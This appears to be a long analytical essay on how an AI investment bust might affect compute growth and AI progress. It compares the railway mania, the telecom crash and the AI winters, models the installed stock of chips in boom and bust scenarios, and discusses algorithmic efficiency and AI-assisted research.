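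The network companies had built for growth that never came. During the boom they repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months, which would multiply it by 16 in a year, when it was doubling about once a year. Laser Focus World, a trade magazine, reported that an industry study had traced the claim to a 1997 press release from WorldCom, a network operator that later went bankrupt. Odlyzko estimates that between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, the amount of long-distance fibre grew fivefold, while better equipment let each fibre carry 100 times as much data. Potential capacity therefore rose about 500-fold, while demand rose about fourfold. In *Growth of the Internet*, Coffman and Odlyzko (2001) argue that the crash came when investors noticed the gap.

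Reports of idle fibre made the waste of money sound much worse than it was. Around 2003, the research firm TeleGeography estimated that only a tenth of long-distance fibres carried any traffic, and that those used only a tenth of their available channels, so 1% of the potential capacity was in use. But Laser Focus World points out that fibre was cheap compared with digging a trench for it, so it made sense to bury many spare strands at once and buy the expensive electronics later.

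Customers gained from the glut. Internet News' *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?* reports that the annual price of a circuit between New York and Los Angeles fell from $1.8 million to less than $150,000 in the two years to early 2002. Users often benefit from an innovation while investors lose money. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovating companies in the United States kept only 3.7% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers.

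But lower prices did not make traffic grow faster. American traffic growth slowed slightly, from about 100% in 2001 to 85% in 2002. Light Reading's *When it comes to carrier pricing of IP bandwidth, there's no bottom* reports that price cuts had not boosted demand, which was growing by 74% a year worldwide. One reason was that most homes and offices still had slow connections to the network, so they could make little use of spare capacity between cities. Odlyzko's explanation is that new uses take about ten years to spread, whatever the price.

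Lightwave's *Bankrupt carriers avoiding price wars, according to TeleGeography research* (2003) reported that new construction had stopped by April 2003. Investment recovered slowly and only partly. American broadband providers spent $102.4 billion in 2022, their highest total since 2001, and $89.6 billion in 2024, according to USTelecom's *2024 Broadband Capex Report*. Both figures are below the $118.1 billion spent in 2000, even before adjusting for inflation. Over the same period the internet became part of almost everything people do, which shows that a technology can transform daily life even if investment never returns to its boom level.

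### The two AI winters

Railway and telecoms companies lost funding for construction, whereas the AI winters cut funding for research, which seems closer to what a pause in AI progress would require.

In 1972 the Science Research Council, which funded much of Britain's academic science, asked the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill to review AI. The main technical criticism in his report, published the following year, was that AI programs solved small problems by searching through possibilities, and that the number of possibilities grows far too quickly for this to work on large problems. A program that has ten options at each step must consider 100,000 sequences of five steps, but 10 billion sequences of ten. Lighthill approved of practical automation and of computer models of the brain, but he thought the attempt to join the two by building general-purpose robots had failed.

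The council then withdrew support from most British AI groups. The projects that lost support included Freddy, a University of Edinburgh robot that could pick the parts of a wooden toy out of a heap and assemble them.

American funding fell for a different reason. In 1969 Congress told the Defense Department to stop paying for research that had no direct military purpose, and the department's research agency, DARPA, moved away from open-ended work. DARPA spent about $15 million on speech recognition between 1971 and 1976. One of the resulting systems, Harpy, could recognise sentences drawn from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words and met the programme's accuracy target, but DARPA declined to fund a follow-up. Few figures exist for total AI funding in these years, so it is hard to say how much it fell during the first AI winter.

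The 1970s slump in AI funding ended within about ten years. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, began using an AI program in 1980 to work out which components each customer's order needed, and reported large savings. Japan started a national AI project in 1982. A year later Britain launched its own, and DARPA began a large programme called Strategic Computing.

Digital's program was an expert system, which applies if-then rules that programmers write after interviewing specialists. Many companies wanted expert systems, and some bought Lisp machines to run them. These computers were designed for Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used, and often cost more than $50,000.

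In 1987 the market for Lisp machines, worth about half a billion dollars, began to collapse because ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems could run the same programs for much less. Expert systems also disappointed their owners, because the rules needed constant rewriting and gave poor answers in situations nobody had foreseen. DARPA cut its AI funding sharply from 1987. Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without reaching its main goals, and Symbolics, the best-known maker of Lisp machines, filed for bankruptcy in 1993.

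These two causes had opposite implications for AI. The failure of expert systems was evidence that hand-written rules were a poor route to intelligence, while the failure of Lisp machines meant AI researchers could buy more computing power for their money. Someone who judged AI's prospects by sales of specialised AI hardware would have wrongly seen the failure of Lisp machines as bad news.

### Backpropagation, convolutional networks and cheap computers

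Some of the ideas behind today's AI date from the AI winters. Most modern models are neural networks trained with backpropagation, which calculates how much each of a network's internal numbers contributed to an error so that training can correct them all at once. Paul Werbos described the method in his Harvard doctoral thesis in 1974, just as funding was falling. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986.

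A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors to every part of an image, so it does not have to learn separately to detect edges in each corner. Kunihiko Fukushima published an early version in 1980 while working for Japan's public broadcaster. In 1989, two years into the second winter, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train a convolutional network to read handwritten postcodes. Bell Labs was owned by AT&T, which had a very profitable telephone business, so the lab did not depend on DARPA or on investors' enthusiasm for AI.

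Good ideas can therefore survive with little funding, at least when they are cheap to test. LeCun's network took about three days to train on a Sun workstation. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy repeated the training on a laptop in 2022, it took about 90 seconds.

Computers improved because people wanted them for office work, science and games, and AI researchers benefited without having to pay for the progress. Intel's 8080 processor of 1974 had about 6,000 transistors, and its Pentium of 1993 had 3.1 million. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used two graphics cards made for video games to train AlexNet, the convolutional network that convinced many researchers that deep learning worked.

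More AI funding probably could not have produced AlexNet around 1990. Epoch AI estimates that training AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. A 1989 workstation performing 1.5 million operations a second would have needed about 10,000 years. Even the fastest supercomputers of the time would have needed several years, and researchers also lacked the large collection of labelled photographs that AlexNet learned from. The AI winters probably delayed progress by less than their length suggests, because slow computers and a lack of data were also holding the field back.

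This reassuring history depends on customers outside AI paying for better chips. In the 1980s AI was a tiny customer of the semiconductor industry, and its troubles made no difference to Intel. Today AI companies are the main buyers of the most advanced chips, and data-centre products bring in most of Nvidia's revenue. If those buyers cut their orders, chipmakers would have less money and less reason to develop the next generation. An AI bust could therefore slow the improvement of computers, which neither AI winter did.

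### Assets that last and assets that age

Railway embankments and buried fibre stay useful for decades, so their owners could wait for demand to catch up. But AI chips lose much of their value within years because newer ones do the same work with less electricity, so idle chips are a poor investment for anyone who expects demand to return in 2035.

The telecoms industry had some short-lived assets too. TAT-8, the first fibre-optic cable across the Atlantic, opened in 1988. Operators shut it down in 2002, when its total capacity was about 6% of what a single wavelength could carry on the newest cables. The trenches and the legal rights to dig them, which were the hardest parts of the network to replace, kept their value best.

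The nearest equivalents in AI are buildings, power plants and connections to the electricity grid. After a five-year bust, a developer with new money could put modern chips into existing data centres, which is faster than building new ones. The buildings would do little for AI progress during the slump, but they could shorten the recovery.

After a bust, the assets also stay where they were built during the boom. William Quinn, a historian of bubbles, tells Harford that funding railways through a bubble gave Britain an inefficient network that still causes problems. Rival companies had built lines between the same towns.

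### Staying in use and getting better

An open railway needs repairs, but it can keep carrying passengers without investment rising every year. In the 1850s, British railway companies invested about £10 million a year, less than a quarter of the 1847 figure. The network still grew by more than half over the decade, and its revenue doubled.

Existing AI models could keep running without new investors, as an open railway could, because customers' payments could cover electricity and replacement chips. But improving the most capable models has involved increasing the computing power used to train them far faster than anything needed to keep trains running. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that this computing power had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

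The growth of internet traffic after 2000 is therefore weaker evidence about catastrophic risk than it first appears. It measures use, while most of the concern about AI is about systems more capable than today's. The progress of fibre-optic equipment is a closer comparison, and the bust did affect it. Laser Focus World reports that equipment makers had heavily promoted ways to get more capacity from each fibre, including a second band of wavelengths, but that after the crash the Japanese company NTT was essentially the only customer for that band. The market for the next generation of equipment had almost disappeared even though traffic was nearly doubling each year, because network owners had so much unused capacity that they had no reason to buy technology that gave them more.

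AI might be less vulnerable to this, because ten copies of a mediocre model do not always replace a very good one. A company with plenty of spare computing power may still pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes. But if most customers decided that existing models were good enough, AI could spread through the economy while spending on more capable systems fell.

### Public funders then, paying customers now

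During the first AI winter, a British research council and an American defence agency could cut off much of the field's funding. AI now has more than a billion users, and its funders include several of the world's richest companies and the governments of rival countries, so one unfavourable report seems very unlikely to end its use or funding.

Paying customers don't fully protect a company from a bust. The companies that made Lisp machines lost theirs to cheaper alternatives, and today's AI developers could lose theirs if open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, become good enough for most work. That would be a disaster for the developers' investors, but the customers would still be using AI. The lost revenue would affect risk mainly by leaving less money for the next generation of models.

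Debt is a less favourable difference. Quinn is reassured that banks mostly stayed out of the railway boom, which limited the damage its collapse did to the rest of the economy. The telecoms companies had borrowed heavily, and many went bankrupt. AI in 2026 is somewhere between the two, because hyperscalers still mainly use their own cash while neoclouds depend on lenders. The more the AI industry borrows, the more likely its next bust is to resemble the telecoms bust of 2002 rather than the railway bust of 1847.

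### Technologies that did not recover

People choose railways and the internet as precedents because both are important today. Nobody would compare AI to the railway mania if Britain had abandoned its railways in 1860. A list made this way will contain only recoveries, even if most technologies never recover from a bust.

Plank roads are a counterexample. In the late 1840s and early 1850s, Americans built thousands of miles of toll roads surfaced with wooden boards, including about 3,500 miles in New York State. Promoters expected the boards to last at least eight years, but they rotted in about four. The companies could not afford to replace them and abandoned most of the roads within a decade or so. Unlike an embankment or a buried cable, a plank road needed a second large investment before the first had paid for itself. A company would be in a similar position if its AI chips became uncompetitive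 before it had repaid the loans it used to buy them, although replacement chips tend to be better than the old ones.

Nuclear power in the United States had a more mixed outcome. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, as costs rose, electricity demand fell short of forecasts and safety rules tightened. The existing plants kept running, and nuclear power still supplies nearly a fifth of American electricity. But the expansion its supporters expected did not happen for decades. If AI followed this path, people would keep using it for years while its capabilities barely advanced.

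Even without the selection problem, the railway mania, the telecoms crash and the two AI winters would be too few cases to give a useful probability. If 30% of technologies never recovered from a bust, four cases picked at random would still all recover about 24% of the time, so four recoveries are compatible with a large risk of permanent failure. The two winters are also hardly independent, since they happened to the same field and involved some of the same people.

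The cases are better evidence about what is possible. They show that shares can lose well over half their value while use of a technology keeps growing, that construction can continue for a year or two after prices start to fall, and that money can return to a field within ten years of a damning official review. Anyone who thinks an AI crash would make transformative AI impossible has to explain why AI would be different. But the cases also give little support for expecting a quick return to rapid progress, because railway and telecoms investment stayed below its peak for so long.

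Investors in the 1840s remembered that railway shares had slumped in the late 1830s and that people who held on had done well. Odlyzko argues that this experience caused the delusions that ruined them, because they took one successful boom as proof that railways would always pay in the end. He is also sceptical of comparisons between railways and AI. He tells Harford that people in the 1840s at least understood how a railway worked and what it was for, and a sceptic could estimate a new line's traffic from the lines that already existed. Nobody can yet make a comparable estimate of what an AI system more capable than any existing one would earn or cost to build.

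## How much computing power would remain after a spending cut?

Installed compute, the total AI computing capacity in operation, would probably keep growing for a year or more after a cut in capital spending. Later, it would fall further and further behind what a continued boom would have produced.

### Fifty million H100s

Epoch AI measures AI compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the on-paper speed of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. Growth has since slowed slightly, to 2.6-fold a year according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, the total would reach just over 50 million by the end of 2026.

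For the stock to have tripled in 2025, chipmakers must have sold about 13 million units that year. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, chipmakers will sell about 33 million units in 2026. Chips less than two years old would then provide about seven-eighths of the world's AI compute.

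### Chips already on the way

Before a chip helps produce a new model, a server company builds it into a rack, a data-centre operator installs the rack and connects it to power, and a developer spends months on experiments and training. The developer may then wait to release the finished model, as OpenAI did for about seven months with GPT-4.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that chips enter use between six weeks and six months after they are sold. The AI cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months. By the end of the year, it had cut this to weeks. A new generation of chips can take much longer. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly kept many of Nvidia's GB200 systems out of use for months after cloud companies received them.

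The lag between selling chips and installing them would by itself let computing power keep growing after a spending cut. Of the 20 million units sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million were running. If sales had stopped then, installing the rest would still have raised working compute by 25% to 67%.

In addition to this, buyers have ordered chips that have not been made yet. The size of these orders is hard to judge from outside, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* must infer even past sales from financial reports and analysts' estimates. Nvidia's forecast of higher revenue for the current quarter suggests the orders will not run out immediately.

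Cutting spending on unfinished data centres takes longer to reduce computing power than cutting spending on chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that some of the hyperscalers' capital spending goes to leases and power contracts for future capacity. A company that stops signing new leases saves money without losing any compute for perhaps two years, whereas a company that cancels the chips for a finished building loses compute within months. Most companies would presumably rather stop signing leases, because an empty building with a grid connection costs a lot and earns nothing.

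Todd made a similar point in reply to the reader who thought an AI crash would do more damage than the dot-com crash. He argued that past investment had already "baked in" much of the growth in compute, so a spending cut might not slow that growth for a couple of years, and by then new advances might have brought investors back. This persuaded the reader to worry less about a spiral in which lower investment slows AI progress and so drives away more investment. A delay of a couple of years seems about right if companies cut spending on land and power, but too long if they cut chip orders.

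### How long do the chips last?

Epoch AI estimates that an AI chip typically lasts three to six years, but chip lifespans are controversial because companies' reported profits depend on them. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that chips last much less time than company accounts assume. Heat and electrical stress wear chips out, and newer chips make them obsolete. Nvidia's GB200, for example, runs trained models four to five times as fast as the older H100.

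But the blogger Sean Goedecke collected some evidence that older chips remain useful. Google says it has eight-year-old chips in constant use, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server containing A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. Fortune (2025) reports an estimate by the research firm Alpine Macro that better software has made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at first.

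Much of the argument that AI chips have short useful lives assumes that the boom continues. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argues that where electricity is scarce, an H100 uses power that a newer chip could use better, so running it makes no sense at any rental price. In a bust, fewer new chips would compete for the same power, so owners would have less reason to scrap old ones. Weak demand might still push rents below the cost of electricity, but owners who switched chips off for that reason could switch them on again later.

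A short bust would barely shrink the existing stock of chips, but a long one could shrink it quickly. Most of the chips are so new that few would wear out in the first two years. But if chips last four years, nearly all those sold in 2025 and 2026 would go out of use in 2029 and 2030.

### A bust year by year

In a simple example of how the gap opens, installed compute starts at 100 units and 10% of it retires each year, so each year's total is 90% of the previous total plus new deliveries. In the boom, deliveries double every year. In the bust, companies accept 80 units they already contracted for, then buy 40 a year.

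| Year | Boom deliveries | Boom total | Bust deliveries | Bust total | Boom total ÷ bust total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100 | – | 100 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 100 | 190 | 80 | 170 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 200 | 371 | 40 | 193 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 400 | 734 | 40 | 214 | 3.4 |

After one year, compute is only about 10% lower than it would have been without the bust. By the third year, it would have been 3.4 times as large without the bust, but it has still more than doubled since the bust began. It would keep rising towards 400 units, the level at which the 10% retired each year equals the 40 units added.

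Measurements can replace some of these inputs. If the stock at the end of 2026 is set to 100, deliveries in 2026 were about 63 on Epoch AI's figures, and they grow 2.5-fold a year in a continued boom. Epoch AI also estimates that a dollar has bought about 30% more AI computing power each year, so a smaller budget in a bust still buys better chips.

The other inputs are guesses. Suppose that 80% of the deliveries planned for 2027 arrive, and that companies then spend half as much on chips each year as in 2026 and still retire 10% of their chips each year.

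| End of year | Boom total | Bust total | Boom total ÷ bust total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 246 | 215 | 1.1 |
| 2028 | 612 | 246 | 2.5 |
| 2029 | 1,528 | 290 | 5.3 |

The gap in 2029 is larger than in the simple example, mainly because deliveries have been more than doubling each year. Changing one input at a time shows how much each affects the result.

| Input changed | Gap at the end of 2029 |
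|---|---|
| None | 5.3 |
| No chips retire | 4.7 |
| 20% of chips retire each year | 5.9 |
| All deliveries planned for 2027 arrive | 4.8 |
| Half of the deliveries planned for 2027 arrive | 6.1 |
| Chip spending from 2028 equals the 2026 level | 3.8 |
| Chip spending from 2028 is a quarter of the 2026 level | 6.6 |
| Without a bust, chip spending would have stopped growing after 2027 | 2.2 |

The dispute over chip lifetimes matters fairly little over three years. The depth of the bust matters more, and how long the boom would otherwise have lasted matters most. For deliveries to grow 2.5-fold a year while chips improve by 30% a year, spending has to nearly double every year. At that rate, spending by the four big hyperscalers would rise from about $730 billion in 2026 to over $5 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy. Measuring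 a bust against the current trend extended to 2029 is therefore likely to exaggerate how much computing power the bust would remove.

### Who gets to use the remaining chips?

The leading developers use a surprisingly small part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these central estimates for the end of 2025:

| Developer | Compute used (million H100-equivalents) |
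|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 |

Together they used about 6 million units, probably less than half of what was running. The rest did things like recommend videos and advertisements, run open-weight models and serve smaller AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had 15–20% between them, so they could double their compute by doubling their share, even if the world's total stopped growing. But some of the other users would be hard to outbid, such as Meta, whose recommendation systems support an advertising business with over $200 billion in annual revenue.

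Developers can also change what they do with the chips they have. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development, including training, and the other half to serve users. Reports collected by Epoch AI suggest that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development that year and $2.7 billion on compute for serving users. Some chips can do both jobs, and Axios reports that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours.

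Suppose a lab rents 100 units of compute for $20 billion a year and uses half for research and half to serve customers, who pay it $25 billion. If demand falls by 40%, the lab needs only 30 units for its customers. If it has plenty of cash, it could keep renting all 100 units and raise its research compute from 50 units to 70, which might speed up its research in the short run.

But the lab also used the lost customers' payments to rent compute. Its revenue is now $15 billion, enough to rent 75 units if it has no other costs. After serving its remaining customers, it has 45 units left for research, 10% less than before. OpenAI and Anthropic are exposed to this problem because they rent almost all their compute. They also can't move every chip that runs their models to research. In 2025, Microsoft may have used up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's whole fleet to run OpenAI models for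 Microsoft's own customers, and OpenAI may have had no control over that compute.

A lab in this position could probably still train a large model. Final training runs take up only a small share of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute, and Epoch AI found the same at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Epoch AI calculates that a lab with a million units could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at the same time. The lab would be more likely to cut experiments, which would slow its search for better methods.

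Large cloud contracts often last five years, so a lab that runs short of money may need to find someone to take over the capacity. SpaceX's recent deals show where such capacity can go, although no bust forced the company to make them. It agreed in May 2026 to rent its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, and it has a deal to rent Google another 110,000 chips for $920 million a month from October. These deals shift compute from SpaceX's own lab to two of that lab's strongest competitors.

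If the same thing happened in a bust, one lab's troubles could leave the most advanced AI research with as much compute as before, controlled by fewer companies. Princeton CITP points out that a buyer of used chips also needs power, cooling and the expertise to run them, so the likely buyers are largely the same companies as the likely sellers. With few outside buyers to absorb a glut, prices would fall, and any large company that still had money could buy chips at a discount. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025.

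### Is a threefold loss by 2031 plausible?

In a discussion of whether generative AI was a bubble, a LessWrong commenter expected developers to train models in 2031 with 200 to 400 times as much compute as the best models in use at the time of the comment. The commenter thought a bust might reduce this to as little as a third, which would still be an increase of roughly 70 to 130 times. A 300-fold increase is just over eight doublings, and cutting it to a third would remove about one and a half of them.

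The estimate is this mild because it requires only one developer to stay in reasonable shape. Google, for instance, might survive a bust and then choose from the failed companies' researchers and nearly finished data-centre sites. By 2030 the survivor would need 2 to 4 gigawatts of computing capacity for training and as much again for serving users. The commenter thought revenue of $40 billion to $80 billion a year should cover the cost.

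OpenAI and Anthropic have both reached that revenue range. OpenAI's annualised revenue is about $50 billion, and Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter. But the commenter's implied cost of $10 billion per gigawatt a year looks too low. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 while its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, which is very roughly $13 billion per gigawatt. Developers also have expenses besides computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, less than 60% of its revenue. At those rates, even the minimum of 4 gigawatts would require about $90 billion of revenue. Google could cover the shortfall itself, but an independent lab would need investors.

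A threefold loss still seems reasonable for a moderate bust. It falls within the range of 2.2 to 6.6 calculated above, although that range is for the world's total compute in 2029 rather than the largest training runs in 2031. The loss should be smaller for the largest runs, because the richest developer can increase its share of the chips.

Growth in computing power may also slow within a few years even without a bust. Vladimir Nesov argues in *Slowdown After 2028*, another LessWrong post, that funding cannot sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. By his figures, the compute used in the largest training runs grows about 3.5-fold a year while budgets are rising, but only 1.4-fold a year once they stop, because better chips are then the only source of growth. If he is right, a bust in 2027 would bring the slowdown forward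 by a few years, and the difference in compute between the boom and bust scenarios would widen more slowly from around 2030.

### What if chipmakers stop expanding too?

All these estimates assume that chips keep improving at the usual rate during a bust, but the loss of AI orders could slow chip development. When a reader of Nesov's post raised this objection, someone replied that it was possible, but that semiconductor advances take many years and the recent surge in AI money had not yet had time to show its effect. If the money has done little to speed up chip progress so far, losing it might not slow progress much either.

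The effect would be small at first, and most of it would come after the first few years. If computing power per dollar stopped improving after 2026, the bust total in the calculation with measured inputs would be 234 instead of 290 in 2029, about a fifth lower, and 249 instead of 432 in 2031. A complete halt is unlikely, since Nvidia has already begun shipping Rubin, its next generation of chips.

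Factories could be a bigger constraint than chip design. They take years to build, and a chipmaker whose orders collapse has little reason to start one. If investors returned in 2030, developers might have the money for a much larger training run but not be able to get enough chips for it. The commenter's threefold estimate is based on revenue being the limit on compute, so it would be too high for a bust deep enough to stop chipmakers from expanding.

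## Would AI keep improving if its computing power grew slowly?

AI would keep improving, because developers regularly find methods that get the same result from less computation. Researchers disagree about whether developers would keep finding such methods as quickly as they do now. If they would, the AI that a continued boom would have produced in 2029 might arrive about a year later after a severe bust. If finding better methods depends on ever larger computers, the delay could be closer to seven years.

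### Effective compute

Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a developer trains a model with 4 times as much computation as last year, using methods that need only a third as much computation for the same result, effective compute has grown 12-fold.

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by choosing a level of performance and tracking how much computation it takes to reach it. The level is often a pretraining loss, which measures how far off a model's predictions are in the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that better algorithms cut the training computation needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

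Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates, ranging from 1.5-fold a year for pretraining small models to 10-fold a year for the whole training process. The latter includes reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and its successes shape further training. A common middle figure is 3-fold a year, from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. All of these estimates are uncertain because little is public about how much computation developers have used since 2024.

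If physical compute grows 4-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, effective compute grows 144-fold in two years. In a bust, physical compute might grow only 1.3-fold a year, roughly what better chips would provide on a flat budget. This table shows how long the same 144-fold growth would then take.

| Efficiency gain before the bust | If the gain is unaffected | If the rate of gain halves | If the gain slows as much as compute does |
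|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 3.9 years | 6.4 years | 10.6 years |
| 3-fold a year | 3.7 years | 6.1 years | 10.6 years |
| 10-fold a year | 2.9 years | 5.2 years | 10.6 years |

When the rate halves, a gain that took one year takes two, so 3-fold growth a year becomes 1.73-fold. The last column has the same value in every row because progress there depends only on how long compute takes to grow 16-fold.

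These inputs are illustrative. The 4-fold figure is close to the long-run trend in the largest training runs, but the world's installed compute is now growing only about 2.6-fold a year. Using that rate instead changes the middle row to 3.0, 5.1 and 7.3 years. With either rate, the results depend more on how slower compute growth affects algorithmic progress than on how fast algorithms were improving before the bust.

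### Do better algorithms need bigger computers?

Algorithmic progress could depend on compute because researchers need large experiments to find new methods, or because the methods help only in large models.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the second possibility in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They wanted to explain an estimate by Ho and colleagues that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They first trained small models, changing one component at a time, and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same loss. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the improvements they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient, well short of the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains.

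Gundlach and colleagues then compared the LSTM and the transformer at a range of sizes. The LSTM was a standard design for language models until the transformer, introduced in 2017, replaced it. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If this trend continues up to the scale of 2023 training runs, switching from the LSTM to an early transformer by itself cuts the computation needed at that scale by a factor of 352. A better rule for balancing model size against training data also helped large models most. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold total gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain.

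On this account, much of what looks like steady algorithmic progress results from growing training budgets. If compute grew more slowly, new methods would help less, and the best ones would be harder to recognise because they might look unimpressive in small experiments.

But the extrapolation is very long. The fitted trend begins with training runs about a millionth the size of those in 2023, and the largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The experiments also leave out everything invented after 2023, including models trained to reason at length before they answer. The transformer would keep its advantage in a bust, because developers would still have the chips they have now. A bust would slow algorithmic progress only to the extent that the next good ideas need larger computers than developers already have.

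In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues that the effect is small. He thinks AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, against their own recent methods rather than a design from 2012. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model in 2026 with three times as much computation as in 2025. Its old methods would have needed ten times the 2025 amount to match the result, so the company records a gain of about 3.3-fold. At the 2025 scale, the new methods might have given a 2.5-fold gain.

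A drop from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold a year is fairly mild, and would put a bust nearer the first column of the table than the second. However, this argument is about how much a method helps once somebody has found it, and finding it takes experiments, which also use chips.

### A forecast in which experiments set the pace

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that experiments are the bottleneck in algorithmic progress. They forecast the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

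Their forecast rests on two equations:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

*Y* is the time horizon, *C* the compute used for training, *A* algorithmic efficiency and *E* the compute used for experiments. In the first equation, the time horizon depends only on effective compute. In the second, more experiments produce faster improvement, but ideas get harder to find as *A* rises, and β sets how much harder.

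Dividing the second equation by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to *E*^λ/*A*^β. This rate stays constant only if *E*^λ and *A*^β grow equally fast, so efficiency must grow at λ/β times the rate of experimental compute. If a developer splits its compute between experiments and training in fixed proportions, the growth rate of the time horizon is then proportional to that of total compute, so halving compute growth also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, as in the last column of the table.

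Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share their methods but differ in training compute. On logarithmic scales, compute and time horizon formed nearly a straight line, as the forecast requires, although it flattened slightly for the largest models. They considered this consistent with their theory but not decisive. When they added human researchers as a second input, they found that halving compute growth cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, if staff numbers keep growing at the old rate.

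They then used OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028 but there is no bust. On those projections, AI would manage month-long tasks half the time in 2033, four years later than the 2029 date on the old trend. It would reach 80% reliability on such tasks seven years later than on that trend. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

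Strict proportionality probably overstates how much algorithms depend on compute. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's later figures, reports that the time horizon had begun to double every three and a half months, or about 10-fold a year, up from 3.3-fold. Whitfill and colleagues treat compute growth as constant over the same period, so something else must have caused the acceleration.

Reinforcement learning is the most likely explanation for how OpenAI's models kept improving when their pretraining hardly did. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two of these models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three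 years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the company's progress came from later stages. Developers can evidently make large gains with a new method when an old one stalls. But reinforcement learning also uses a lot of computation, and OpenAI had more chips to try it with every year, so these gains are not evidence that progress would have continued without the additional chips.

### Can AI do the research instead?

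New money would matter less if AI could take over the work of improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that speeds up even when human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stay the same. In their model it happens when three quantities multiply to more than 1:

- the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort
- the gain in research effort from more capable AI
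- the gain in AI capability from more efficient algorithms

They set the first quantity at 1, since efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and set the third quantity at 6.5. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5). They roughly estimate that each point raises it by 9%, so the product is about 0.6.

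A feedback loop of 0.6 still speeds up progress. Each 1% gain in efficiency makes AI better at research, which yields another 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of about 2.5%. The same loop would magnify the effect of a bust, because developers who miss a 1% gain when they cannot afford the experiments also miss the follow-on gains. Below the threshold, AI research speeds up progress, but progress still depends just as much on outside inputs.

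When Cunningham and colleagues published their estimate in September 2026, they thought the feedback was getting stronger. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team's main estimate is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

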